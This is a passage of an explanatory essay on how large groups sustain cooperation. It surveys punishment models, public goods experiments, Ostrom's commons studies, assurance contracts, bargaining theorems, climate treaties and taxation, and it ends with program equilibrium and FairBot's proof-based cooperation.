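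*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) argues that cooperation can evolve without competition between groups if punishers let some offences go and offenders contribute more after being punished. *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* (Rebers and Koopmans, 2012) found that people punished defectors more when their group was competing with another, which gives some experimental support to the rival account that relies on such competition. But this finding shows how people respond to competition today, and is only weak evidence about how the habit of punishing arose.

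Henrich and Boyd propose a different way to offset the punishers' disadvantage, which is people's tendency to copy whatever most others do. In their model, α is the weight, between 0 and 1, that people give to copying the majority instead of copying the successful. Conformity can sustain contributions without any punishment only if α is above one half, and then no new practice could ever spread, however useful. To sustain punishment, α needs only to exceed roughly

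error rate × (cost to the punisher ÷ loss to the offender).

With 1% errors and the payoffs in the example above, this is about 0.003. If conformity is weaker than that, punishing non-punishers can help. It is needed only when one person fails to contribute and another fails to punish him, so it barely reduces the punishers' payoffs. If people also punish those who don't punish non-punishers, and so on, then at some stage even the weakest conformity is enough to keep them punishing, and punishment at that stage supports punishment at every earlier one.

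The regress can therefore be short. Group size doesn't appear in the formula, but this is partly because Henrich and Boyd measure payoff differences relative to the largest possible difference, which grows with the group. Conformity also works against punishers while they are a minority, so it can preserve punishment more easily than start it.

### Punishing together

Punishers could avoid acting alone if they knew in advance how many others would join in. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010), people willing to punish first send a costly signal, then punish only if enough others have signalled too. The punishers' total loss also falls as more of them take part. If m people punish a free-rider, each loses k/m², where k is what a lone punisher would lose, so together they lose k/m. Ten punishers therefore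 lose a fifth as much in total as two would.

Punishers do better than non-punishers only in groups that have exactly as many punishers as punishment requires. If there are too few, they have signalled for nothing. If there are more than enough, any one of them could have left the punishing to the others. In groups of 18 that last 25 rounds on average, with r = 2, groups with exactly enough punishers can be common enough to keep a stable mixture of punishers and non-punishers in the population, provided that punishers act only when there are at least four of them.

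Second-order free-riders can join this mixture but can't take it over. They replace the people who contribute only after a punishment, while the share of punishers stays about the same, because somebody still has to be pivotal.

However, a population with no punishers is also stable if groups form at random. When group members were slightly related, as in human foraging bands, rare punishers could spread if r was 4 but not if it was 2. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles found similar results in groups of 72, provided cooperation was somewhat more productive.

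A group of a thousand would need more than four punishers. Under the model's parameters, each of the four would lose about 93 units helping to punish 996 people in the first round, and would gain only about 25 units from 25 rounds of full cooperation. But each punisher's loss falls with the square of the number of punishers, so that number has to grow only with the square root of group size to keep the loss constant.

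In *Larger groups may alleviate collective action problems*, Hwang (2009) derives a similar square root from a theory of battles that Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. When everyone in an army can attack at once, its strength grows with the square of its numbers. If punishers fight together and defectors fight one at a time, x punishers can defeat y defectors when x is greater than √y. Four punishers can therefore defeat 10 defectors, and 11 can defeat 100. In simulations that started with everyone defecting, defectors made up 93% of a population of 90 in the long run, compared with 3% of a population of 900.

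In Hwang's model, punishers lose nothing unless they get hurt, and in a large enough group they almost never do. This eliminates second-order free-riding, but only by assuming that punishers lose practically nothing, and Henrich and Boyd object to that assumption. Large groups also have this advantage only if defectors stay disorganised. If defectors form gangs that grow in proportion to the population, the number of punishers must grow in proportion too.

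Hwang cites an experiment by Jeffrey Carpenter (2007) as evidence that larger groups can keep punishing free-riders. Large groups contributed no less than small ones because people in them punished almost as much as those in small groups.

### Paying an institution to punish

A group can also pay inspectors out of the common good. Members then can't contribute to it without also paying their share of the punishment.

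Suppose that r = 2, an audit costs 5 units, and the group audits 1% of its members in each round. In a group of a thousand, the ten audits use 50 of the 2,000 units that full contribution produces, or 2.5%. The share is the same in a group of a million. But as we saw with random auditing, the penalty has to be about 100 units, which is what a contributor earns in fifty rounds. Auditing 10% of members would reduce the required penalty to about 10 units but would use a quarter of what the group produces.

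In *The co-evolution of social institutions, demography, and large-scale human cooperation*, Powers and Lehmann simulate how such an institution might arise. People in the simulation live on separate patches of land, where they can form a social group or stay out of it. Members bear a fixed cost to bargain over what share of their common good to spend on punishing non-contributors. The rest goes into technology, such as irrigation, that lets the patch support more people.

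In these simulations, institutions spread if groups started small. Cooperation then made the groups grow, and the punishments kept working even in very large groups. Successful groups put just enough resources into punishment to make defection unprofitable. Their rules spread because larger groups sent out more migrants, who took the rules with them. In a single undivided population, everyone lives under the same rules, so nobody gains an advantage from preferring better ones.

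Giving officials a budget to punish free-riders is one of the few mechanisms that still works as a group grows, but the simulations assume that officials always spend the budget as intended. Real officials may take bribes or punish their enemies, and supervising them is another common good that people can leave others to provide.

Another kind of institution limits how much people can contribute instead of fining them. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2016) tested one in *Institutionalize Reciprocity to Overcome the Public Goods Provision Problem*. Each member of a group of four had 100 points per round, and the experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6. The limit started at 10 points and rose by 10 whenever everyone contributed the maximum. If anyone gave less, it fell to the lowest contribution. People earned an average of 2,643 points over 20 rounds, compared with 2,274 without a limit and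 2,280 when the limit was only a recommendation. They would have earned 2,000 each if no one had ever contributed.

Nobody has to give up any of their own payoff to enforce this rule, and nobody has to decide how to respond to a free-rider. But the limit rises only when everyone contributes, so in a large group occasional mistakes would keep it low.

### Enforcing useless rules

A fine can make people contribute even when contributing does no good. Suppose r is 0.5, so that contributing destroys half of what people give. In a group of ten, a player who contributes one unit loses 0.95, so an expected fine of one unit will make her contribute anyway. If everyone does, each player ends up with half a unit instead of the full unit she would have kept.

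Boyd and Richerson (1992) showed in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* that obeying a rule can be evolutionarily stable whatever the rule demands. This requires that people punish both those who break the rule and those who fail to punish rule-breakers, and that the penalties are severe enough. A village could enforce a ruinous feud this way as easily as the clearing of ditches. Each villager may dislike the feud but take part because the others would punish him if he didn't.

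So the better a group solves second-order free-riding, the more firmly it can also hold its members to harmful customs. Henrich and Boyd's conformists can sustain such customs too, because they keep punishing whatever most people around them punish.

### What people do when they can punish

Selfish players in a one-off game would never pay to punish, so letting them punish should make no difference. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) tested this on 112 students in Zurich. The students played in groups of four, each with 20 tokens per round, and everyone in a group received 0.4 tokens for each token the group contributed. They played ten rounds with punishment allowed and ten without. Each punishment point took away 10% of the punished player's earnings for the round and cost the punisher at least one token.

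Some students stayed in the same group throughout, while others joined a new random group in each round. Nobody could identify a particular person from one round to the next, so no one had a reputation to protect. The table shows average contributions out of 20.

| Groups | No punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, all rounds | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
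| Same members | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| New members each round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |

People punished free-riders even when grouped with strangers in the last round, when they had nothing to gain by it. The further someone's contribution fell below the others' average, the more heavily they punished that person. In groups that stayed together, 89% of those punished for giving less than everything gave more in the next round. The cost of punishment lowered earnings at first. From the fourth round, fixed groups earned more with punishment than without it, and by the end they earned about 20% more. In groups whose members changed, earnings were higher with punishment only in the last two rounds.

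The results show that second-order free-riding is a smaller obstacle than it would be if everyone acted selfishly, at least in groups of four in Zurich. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds, and members could pay one token to take three from another member. The table shows average contributions out of 20 for some of the cities.

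| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In five of the 16 cities, the opportunity to punish made no significant difference to contributions. People in every city punished free-riders, but in some they also punished people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. Contributions were lower in cities with more antisocial punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.90.

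Revenge was probably one of the motives, since people who had been punished in one round tended to punish contributors in the next. Antisocial punishment was also more severe in countries with a weaker rule of law and in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. With one group of students per city, we can't tell what causes what. Still, private punishment seems to work best in places that already have good courts, and this pattern counts against the idea that people punish one another effectively wherever the law is weak.

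Even when punishment increases contributions, it may not be worth the cost. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size (from 2 to 20), the number of rounds (from 1 to 30) and whether players could talk. It tested 360 conditions on 7,100 people, comparing each game with punishment to an otherwise identical one without it.

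Punishment increased average contributions from 73% to 80% of what people had, but it reduced average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63. On this scale, 0 is what people earn if nobody contributes, and 1 is what they earn if everybody does and nobody spends anything on punishment. In a second set of games, with each condition repeated about ten times, average earnings fell only from 0.72 to 0.68, but the effect ranged from a rise in one setting (0.63 to 0.81) to a fall in another (0.72 to 0.40).

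The most important predictor of punishment's effect was whether players could message one another. When Alsobay and colleagues scrambled this information, their statistical model's errors grew by 60%, more than three times the increase from scrambling any other feature. Communication made punishment more beneficial, perhaps because players could agree on what deserved punishment and who should carry it out, as in the models of coordinated punishment. Longer games made punishment more beneficial only if players could communicate, so the late gains that Fehr and Gächter saw in silent groups may not be typical.

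The cost and severity of punishment hardly mattered, although researchers have studied both extensively. Group size wasn't among the most important features either. That is mildly encouraging for large-scale cooperation, but the largest groups had only 20 members.

### Punishment by two neighbours

In a large group, people may be able to punish a free-rider without giving up anything extra. If one of Hume's thousand owners neglects the ditches, a neighbour can refuse to lend him a plough. Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues (2016), in *Think global, act local*, tested this idea in groups of 17 to 60 people, averaging 39. In each of 20 rounds, everyone had 20 units to keep or contribute, with r = 2. Each person then played a prisoner's dilemma with two fixed neighbours, in which she could pay 6 units to give a neighbour 18.

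People who could see how much their neighbours had contributed to the common good contributed about 5.7 units more on average than people in groups without this information, and their contributions held steady while the others' declined. They helped neighbours who had contributed less than themselves about 20 percentage points less often than people in the other groups helped any neighbour. Overall, people still helped their neighbours about equally often in both conditions.

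A person who punishes by refusing to help saves 6 units in that round, although her neighbour may later refuse to help her. She therefore has much less reason to leave the punishing to others (second-order free-riding).

Low contributors gave about two units more after both neighbours had refused to help them, but no more after only one had. The payoffs may explain why. In a group of 39, contributing all 20 units leaves a person about 19 units worse off. Help from one neighbour is worth 18 units, slightly less than this loss, while help from both is worth 36.

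Contributions were no lower in the larger groups. Hauser and colleagues then ran the experiment with a group of 1,000 people, each with a single partner. Contributions were again stable when partners could see them, and declined when people saw only the contribution of a random stranger. The difference between the conditions was smaller this time, about 1.5 units, as we might expect when each person could lose only one partner's help.

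This is the best experimental evidence in this section that punishment can work in a large group. Each person needs to watch only one or two others, however many people share the common good. But the method requires neighbours to value each other's help, stay neighbours, and see what the other contributed. For a good such as a stable climate, even next-door neighbours may not be able to see what a person contributes.

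### Ostrom's evidence from the field

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) examines how people manage shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals, in some cases for centuries. She compared arrangements that lasted with others that failed. In the lasting ones, users usually monitored one another or employed monitors who answered to them. Penalties were mild for a first offence and grew with repeated or serious ones. Large systems were made up of small groups nested inside bigger organisations.

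Many of these communities made monitoring easy or even profitable. Where farmers take turns to draw water from a canal, the next in line is waiting and will notice if someone takes too long. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who fined people for grazing too many cows kept half of each fine. In some Japanese villages, guards who caught people breaking the rules of the common forest could demand cash and saké from them. A guard who profits from catching offenders might invent some, which is one reason to make monitors answerable to the people who use the resource.

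Mild first penalties are surprising because they are often smaller than what the offender gained. Ostrom argues that most users are willing to follow the rules as long as others do. Their situation is closer to an Assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma, so a small fine is enough to remind an offender that people are watching and to reassure everyone else that he didn't get away with it. A heavy fine could ruin someone who made a mistake or had a bad year, and he might then want the kind of revenge that Herrmann and colleagues observed.

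Her cases involved about 50 to 15,000 people, all of whom depended heavily on the resource, and the authorities generally let them make their own rules. These groups are far larger than those in most experiments, but she chose them for what we could learn from them, so we can't use them to estimate how often groups of that size succeed.

Such arrangements might extend to larger groups through nesting, in which small groups are themselves members of a larger one. One irrigation federation in the Philippines consisted of nine smaller associations, each of which organised its own members' work. The federation had to keep track of only nine associations, and each association only of its own farmers. With ten members at every level, six levels would be enough for a million people. The higher levels could penalise a whole association for falling short and leave its members, who know one another,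 to find out who was responsible.

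## Contracts and voluntary agreements in large groups

Hume's owners could instead sign a contract to drain the meadow. If a court will enforce it, nobody who signs can free-ride, so the owners don't need to be patient or punish one another. But signing is voluntary, and an owner who expects the others to drain the meadow without him has a reason not to sign.

### The stag hunt

In his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined hunters trying to catch a deer. They succeed only if they all stay at their posts, but any hunter who sees a hare may run after it and let the deer escape. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It is the best-known example of an Assurance game, in which each player wants to cooperate only if he expects the others to.

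A contract can turn the public goods game into something similar to the stag hunt. Suppose the contract takes effect only if everyone signs, and everyone must then contribute. A player who signs gets r if all the others sign and 1 if anyone refuses, while a player who refuses always gets 1. Signing is never worse and sometimes better, so the temptation to free-ride disappears. A player who signs also loses nothing if someone else refuses, whereas a stag hunter gets nothing if the others leave to chase hares.

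Abram Demski, who studies how future AI systems might reason and cooperate, thinks most apparent prisoner's dilemmas are really stag hunts. The blog post *Defining and Starting to Scale Cooperation* discusses his view and agrees that repetition, reputation and contracts let people cooperate in small groups. But a stag hunt that needs hundreds of people will probably fail, because everyone knows that somebody is likely to let the others down.

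If each person independently signs with probability 99%, a group of 100 all sign only 37% of the time, and a group of a thousand about 0.004% of the time. When refusals are accidents, the group can ask again until everyone signs, which would take about three attempts on average for 100 people and about 23,000 for a thousand. Asking again won't help if someone doesn't want the meadow drained. An owner who does want it drained may also hold out until the others pay him to sign, since each owner can veto the contract.

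### Contracts that don't need everyone

An assurance contract, as economists call it, binds only if enough people sign. The threshold can be set at, say, 90% of people, so that a few refusals don't block the contract. Forethought's essay *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) models an assurance contract as part of its discussion of how people in a very wealthy future might pay for things that many of them value for moral reasons, such as poverty relief.

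In the example, 1,000 people each decide whether to sign the contract without knowing what the others will do. If at least 900 sign, each signer pays $1, $900 goes to a common good, and any money above that is wasted. Each person values a dollar spent on the good at one cent, so everyone gets a benefit worth $9, including those who didn't sign. If fewer than 900 sign, nobody pays.

A signature makes a difference only if exactly 899 of the other 999 people sign. The signer is then pivotal, and she gains $9 − $1 = $8. If 900 or more of the others sign, she would have had her $9 anyway and wastes a dollar. She is therefore indifferent between signing and not signing when

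8 × P(exactly 899 others sign) = P(at least 900 others sign).

Everyone signing is not an equilibrium, because no single signature would be needed. There is an equilibrium in which nobody signs, and another in which 900 named people sign, since the contract would fail if any one of them didn't. But everyone would rather be one of the other 100. If nothing determines who those 100 are, the natural equilibrium to consider is one in which everyone signs with the same probability.

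In this example, that probability is about 89.5%. Exactly 899 others then sign about 3.7% of the time, so the chance of being pivotal is worth about 30 cents. At least 900 others sign about 30% of the time, when one more signature isn't needed, so a signer also wastes about 30 cents on average. Counting all 1,000 people, the contract takes effect about 33% of the time.

In larger groups, a signer is less likely to be pivotal. The number of signatures typically varies by an amount proportional to √n, so the chance that it lands exactly one short of the target is proportional to 1/√n. The gain from the contract must grow with √n to make up for this.

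| Group size | Benefit to each person, per $1 paid, at which a 90% contract succeeds half the time |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | $12 |
| 1,000,000 | $376 |
| 100,000,000 | $3,760 |

If 100 million people could each get a $900 benefit for $1, the contract would succeed only about 0.1% of the time. (Forethought gives 0.001%, but solving its equation gives the higher figure.) If the benefit were $90,000 each, the contract would succeed 99% of the time.

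In the public goods game, the outcome again depends on whether r or r/n stays fixed as the group grows. With r/n = 0.5, a 90% contract among 1,000 players gives each player 450 units in return for one, and it succeeds about 99% of the time. Adding players makes success more likely, because the gain grows with n and the difficulty only with √n. With r = 2, each player gets only 1.8 units in return for one, and the contract succeeds less than once in 10¹⁵ tries.

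### Bonuses, matching funds and changed preferences

In 1998, the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract, which pays a bonus to everyone who signed if the contract fails. This rules out the equilibrium in which nobody signs, because a lone signer would collect the bonus. But Forethought objects that people refuse mainly because they hope the contract will succeed without them, and a bonus paid only after failure doesn't remove that hope.

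How much the bonus helps depends on who pays for it. If the organiser recovers the money by charging signers more when the contract succeeds, each signer expects to pay back as much as she receives, so the chance of success in the example with 1,000 people stays at 33%. If an outside donor offers signers ten cents each, the chance rises to just over 40%. For the 100 million people who each stand to get $900, the same offer raises the chance from about 0.1% to about 16%. Forethought expects such bonuses to make little difference, but that looks too pessimistic here. However, the donor must be prepared to lose about $9 million, and offering the bonus is itself a contribution to the common good.

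Quadratic funding depends on donors even more. It tops up donations until the total equals the square of the sum of the individual donations' square roots. If a thousand people give $1 each, the project receives $1 million, and somebody else has to supply $999,000 of it. Forethought sees no obvious source for that money without a government that can levy taxes.

A stranger objection applies to agents who can change their own preferences, as Forethought thinks advanced technology may allow. Suppose an organiser knows everyone's preferences perfectly and offers a unanimous contract to exactly those people who would gain from it. Someone who anticipates this can change her preferences so that she no longer wants the good the contract would provide. The organiser then leaves her out, and she avoids contributing to something she originally wanted. Everyone else has the same reason to do this,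 and if they all do, nobody is left to sign the contract.

The organiser could promise to include anyone who had ever cared about the good. Anyone who changed their preferences to escape the deal would then wreck it instead. But this works only if the organiser makes the promise before people change their preferences, so each side has a reason to commit first. People today can't change their preferences so easily, though they can pretend not to care.

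### Staying out of the agreement

These contracts ask everyone for the same fixed payment. Other agreements might charge people according to how much they value the good, or produce more of it as more people join. Saijo and Yamato (2009), in *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation*, show that a large class of such agreements can't attract everyone either. In their model, people first decide whether to join. Those who join then decide how much of the good to produce and who pays for it. Those who stay out pay nothing and still enjoy whatever the others produce.

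In one example, two people with incomes of 3 and 4 value y units of the good at 2 ln y and 3 ln y. If both join, they pay 2 and 3 under the efficient agreement, which produces 5 units.

| | Payoff if both join | Payoff if only the other joins |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Second person | 5.8 | 6.1 |

Each of the two people would rather stay out, because the other will still buy some of the good for himself. Saijo and Yamato prove that full participation fails in groups of every size when people have preferences of this form.

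With another standard type of preference, the outcome depends on how much weight people give to private goods. The table shows how small this weight must be for the member who contributes least to be willing to join.

| Group size | Weight on private goods above which she stays out |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 10 | 2.9% |
| 100 | 0.16% |
| 1,000 | 0.011% |

In a group of ten, even someone who would spend 97% of her income on the common good if she were alone may prefer to let the others provide it. Saijo and Yamato see this as support for Olson's view of large groups.

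Their most general theorem covers agreements in which the remaining members don't cut their contributions when someone stays out. Spending on the good then falls by no more than that person would have paid. She therefore stays out if she values keeping a dollar at least as much as having another dollar spent on the good, as nearly everyone does in a large group.

To get everyone to join, then, the members must threaten to cut production if anyone stays out. An organiser who controls production could refuse to produce anything unless everybody joined, but one person's refusal to join would then stop the project. If the members control production, they have to be willing to give up some of the good themselves. People may be more willing to do this than the theory predicts. In experiments that Saijo and Yamato cite, cooperation emerged through spiteful behaviour.

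The theorems assume that people know one another's preferences and incomes, that they decide only once whether to join, and that the group can produce any amount of the good. For an all-or-nothing good such as a bridge, Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) note that some equilibria are efficient and that no set of players can gain by abandoning them together. The players still have to agree on who will pay.

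### The hope that bargaining is enough

Many economists believe that people who can bargain freely will find some efficient deal, an idea known as the Coase theorem, after Ronald Coase. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) gives its modern conditions: property rights must be well defined and perfectly enforced, everyone must have complete information, and negotiation must cost nothing.

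Mancur Olson returned to the problem late in his career with the economist Avinash Dixit. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (1997), they argue that bargaining isn't fully voluntary unless people can decline to take part, so they add an earlier stage in which each person decides whether to participate. In their model of a public good, the outcomes range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and even a very small transaction cost eliminates the efficient equilibrium. When people decide at random whether to participate, the chance of an efficient outcome falls as the group grows.

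Healy (2007), in *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies*, shows with two people that a fair deal can be less stable than an unfair one. If each pays 3 under the efficient deal, both get 12, but either can get 13 by opting out while the other still pays, because half of the public good is still provided. If one person pays 6 and the other pays nothing, the payer gets 9. She stays in the deal because opting out would eliminate the whole good and leave her with only 8.

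A defender of the Coase theorem can reply that a good from which nobody can be excluded violates the theorem's condition about property rights. Ellingsen and Paltseva therefore consider goods whose owners can charge for access. In their example, two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good one together, each gains 8. But if one family refuses, the other will buy the poor cable and later sell it access. The family that refused then gains 10 and the buyer gains 5, so each family would rather be the one that refuses.

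This example holds only if a family can commit to not hearing offers and its neighbours cannot get round that commitment. Paltseva and Ellingsen's *Confining the Coase Theorem* presents a later model in which contracts between two players are always efficient, but voluntary agreements among more than two can fail.

More rounds of bargaining can overcome the problem in theory. In Okada's *Dynamic bargaining with voluntary participation and externalities* (2022), players renegotiate any contract until everyone has joined. If the chance that talks break down after each round is small enough, there is an efficient equilibrium in which everybody joins at once. A player who stays out can't count on free-riding for long, since the others will soon reopen the contract. This result requires members to keep reopening the contract until the last person joins, which may be hard to arrange among a million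 people.

Hong and Lim (2016) tested Dixit and Olson's game in the laboratory. Groups fell short of full efficiency but did better than the theory predicted, particularly when there were more players.

### When people don't know what others want

So far we have assumed that everyone knows how much everyone else values the good. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) drop this assumption in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*. In their model, a group can adopt a proposal only if everyone agrees, and each person alone knows how much they would gain or lose from it. If people's valuations are independent, the probability that the group adopts the proposal when doing so would be efficient goes to zero as the group grows. They give an example in which this happens even though everyone knows that adopting the proposal is efficient.

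Suppose a good costs $1 per person, and each person is equally likely to value it at 50 cents or at $2. The average value is $1.25, so a group of a thousand should almost certainly buy it. An organiser would like to charge more to those who value it at $2, but any one of them can claim to value it at 50 cents, and the claim will hardly change the group's decision. The organiser can therefore collect little more than 50 cents per person, about half the cost.

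A unanimity rule doesn't help, since the result already assumes one. Extra rounds of bargaining over the same decision don't help either, because the argument applies to any procedure that lets people refuse a deal that would leave them worse off. The result does depend on how the cost grows with the group. If the good costs $100 in total however many people use it, a thousand people can pay ten cents each, and none of them has a reason to lie or refuse. As with Oliver and Marwell's bridges, the pessimistic conclusion applies to goods whose cost rises in proportion to the group.

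In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) analyze the cases between these two extremes. A project succeeds if at least m of n people take part, and success gives everyone the same benefit v. Each person has a private cost of taking part, which may be close to zero or higher than v. As n grows, the project almost always succeeds if m grows more slowly than n^(2/3), and almost always fails if m grows faster.

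A rough calculation explains this exponent. If about m people take part, the chance that any one of them is pivotal is roughly 1/√m. Only people whose cost is below about v/√m will then take part, and their number is proportional to n/√m. To supply the m participants, n/√m must grow at least as fast as m, so m can grow no faster than n^(2/3). This limit is 100 for a thousand people and about 215,000 for 100 million, so the share of people the project needs would have to fall from something like 10% to 0.2%.

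An organiser can help by asking for volunteers first. If at least m people volunteer, the organiser picks m of them at random, and otherwise nobody does anything. The volunteers who are picked know the project will fail without them, so they do their part. Battaglini and Palfrey prove that in large groups this is close to the best any organiser can do without payments or coercion.

An organiser doesn't change the limit of n^(2/3), because a potential volunteer is still unlikely to be pivotal. But with an organiser, the chance of success declines slowly as the group grows and never reaches zero, whereas without one it drops to exactly zero once the group passes a certain size. Battaglini and Palfrey think such organisations can work well for groups of thousands, but not for countries with tens of millions of citizens.

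### Climate treaties

Countries negotiating a climate treaty face the situation these models describe. Each can refuse to sign, all benefit from the others' emissions cuts, and no court can compel them to join. In the early 1990s, Scott Barrett and other economists concluded that self-enforcing treaties would be either small or ineffective, especially when cooperation offered large gains.

In a simple version of their models, each unit of emissions a country cuts is worth 1 to every country, and cutting *a* units costs that country *a*²/2. A country acting alone cuts one unit, because a second would cost it more than it gained. If *k* countries sign a treaty that maximises their joint payoff, each cuts *k* units.

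Suppose one of them leaves. It goes back to cutting one unit, and each of the k − 1 remaining members cuts one unit less, so total cuts fall by 2k − 2. The country that left saves (k² − 1)/2 in costs. It does better by staying only if

2k − 2 > (k² − 1)/2,

which simplifies to k < 3. At k = 3 it is indifferent, so no treaty with more than three members holds together, however many countries there are. With 200 countries, total cuts are 200 units without a treaty, 206 with a treaty of three, and 40,000 if everyone joins.

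The public goods game gives a similar result. Suppose that some of 1,000 players sign a contract to contribute, and the signers cancel it if they no longer gain from it. If more players sign than are needed for the signers to gain, members leave until losing one more would make the rest cancel.

| | r = 2 | r/n = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Signers in a stable agreement | 501 | 3 |
| Signer's payoff | 1.002 | 1.5 |
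| Outsider's payoff | 2.002 | 2.5 |
| Payoff if everyone contributed | 2 | 500 |

A large agreement is stable when its signers gain almost nothing from it, but when full cooperation would make everyone 500 times better off, only three players sign.

Governments have nevertheless concluded more than 1,200 multilateral environmental agreements since 1800, counting amendments and protocols, and some have many members. One possible reason is that some treaties require little more than their members would have done anyway. Another is that countries can use their many other dealings with one another to put pressure on a country that stays out.

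In 2015, William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff would let members deny non-members favourable terms of trade, even though they can't exclude them from the benefits of a stable climate. Members may even gain from charging the tariff, which would reduce second-order free-riding. In Hauser and colleagues' experiment, people similarly punished low contributors by withholding help in a separate game.

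In Nordhaus's simulations, small tariffs could hold a large club together at modest carbon prices, but this was harder at high prices. The simple model suggests this is because the saving from leaving grows roughly with the square of the cuts a treaty demands, while the harm from a given tariff stays the same. A club also has to be large before its tariffs hurt anyone much, so starting one is a stag hunt, in which a country may want to join only if it expects many others to. Outsiders may also retaliate with tariffs of their own.

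### Compulsory taxation

A state can require people to take part instead of letting them decide. Dixit and Olson find that a form of coercion restores efficiency in their model, and Battaglini and Palfrey conclude that very large societies need an institution, such as a government, with the authority to enforce compliance. In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed that a benevolent planner who doesn't need people's consent can always get them to reveal enough of their private information to reach an efficient decision.

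Everyone can gain a lot when all have to contribute to a common good. In an example from Forethought, ten billion people share $100 trillion equally. Each values a dollar spent on her own projects five billion times as much as a dollar spent on a good that everyone values. Left to themselves, they spend nothing on the common good. If a tax makes everyone pay, the others together contribute nearly ten billion dollars for each dollar a person gives up, so they all prefer to put $99 trillion into the common good. By Forethought's formula, this nearly doubles each person's payoff, from 260 to 505.

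These figures depend on people responding to how much good their money does. Forethought notes that many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to such causes whatever the price, in which case cooperation wouldn't increase total spending. Taxes take money from people who don't want what the majority votes for, and may not fund common goods that only a minority wants. Forethought nonetheless prefers taxation to voluntary contracts for funding common goods, but hopes that people who reason alike might cooperate without either.

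Compulsion again requires Hume's magistrates, and somebody has to stop them from spending a flood-defence tax on a palace. But citizens then need to watch only a few rulers instead of millions of taxpayers. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's example of one seller and many buyers, a single public signal can keep the seller honest however many buyers there are. However, a buyer punishes a bad seller by shopping elsewhere, which is in her own interest, while a citizen who stops paying her taxes in protest risks prison if nobody joins her.

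Removing a bad government is therefore a common good too. If a successful protest needs a fixed share of the population, the number of protesters required grows in proportion to n, faster than n^(2/3). Battaglini and Palfrey's result then implies that purely voluntary protest almost always fails in a large enough country. Elections make the task easier because voting takes so little effort, but they work only if the people who control the police and the army accept the result. Those people are few enough to watch one another and to know that their own choices matter, so cooperation among millions may depend on whether a much smaller group keeps its agreements.

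## Agents that can read each other's programs

Hume thought his two neighbours could drain their meadow partly because each could easily learn what the other intended. Computer programs might give larger groups the same advantage. Suppose each player in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma submits a program to play on her behalf, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. A player can then commit to cooperating only with a program that will cooperate in return, and the other program can check that commitment by reading her code. The players can therefore cooperate without a court or the prospect of meeting again.

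A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one per player, such that no player gains by submitting a different one.

### Cooperating with exact copies

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers a program that cooperates if the other program matches it character for character and defects otherwise. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with r = 1.5, each player gets 1.5 if both submit this program. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 1.

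Tennenholtz extends this to n players, with programs that punish anyone whose code differs from theirs. In the public goods game, they punish by keeping their units. With r = 2, a player in a group of a thousand gets 2 if she submits the agreed program and at most 1 if she doesn't, however impatient she is. Players who switch together can't all gain either, because they lose everyone else's contributions. The agreed program also easily passes the invasion test, since its copies defect against any rare program of another kind.

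Small mistakes can break this arrangement, though. In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), a podcast interview, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that a single extra space would be enough. So would writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" instead of "if they match, cooperate, otherwise defect". A thousand players could avoid this by all using the same file, but they would have to agree on it first, and anyone who updated her copy would end cooperation for everybody.

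### Cooperation by proof

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, however it is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies one such program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove from the axioms of arithmetic that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot.

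When FairBot meets another FairBot, each seems to need a proof about the other before it can act, so we might expect them to go round in circles and defect. In fact they cooperate, for the following reason:

1. By the way the programs work, if there is a proof that the first will cooperate, the second cooperates, and vice versa.
2. Therefore, if there is a proof that both will cooperate, both do cooperate.
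3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that if a system of arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", it can also prove X.
4. Let X be "both programs cooperate". The system can prove step 2 by examining the code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. Each program finds this proof and cooperates.

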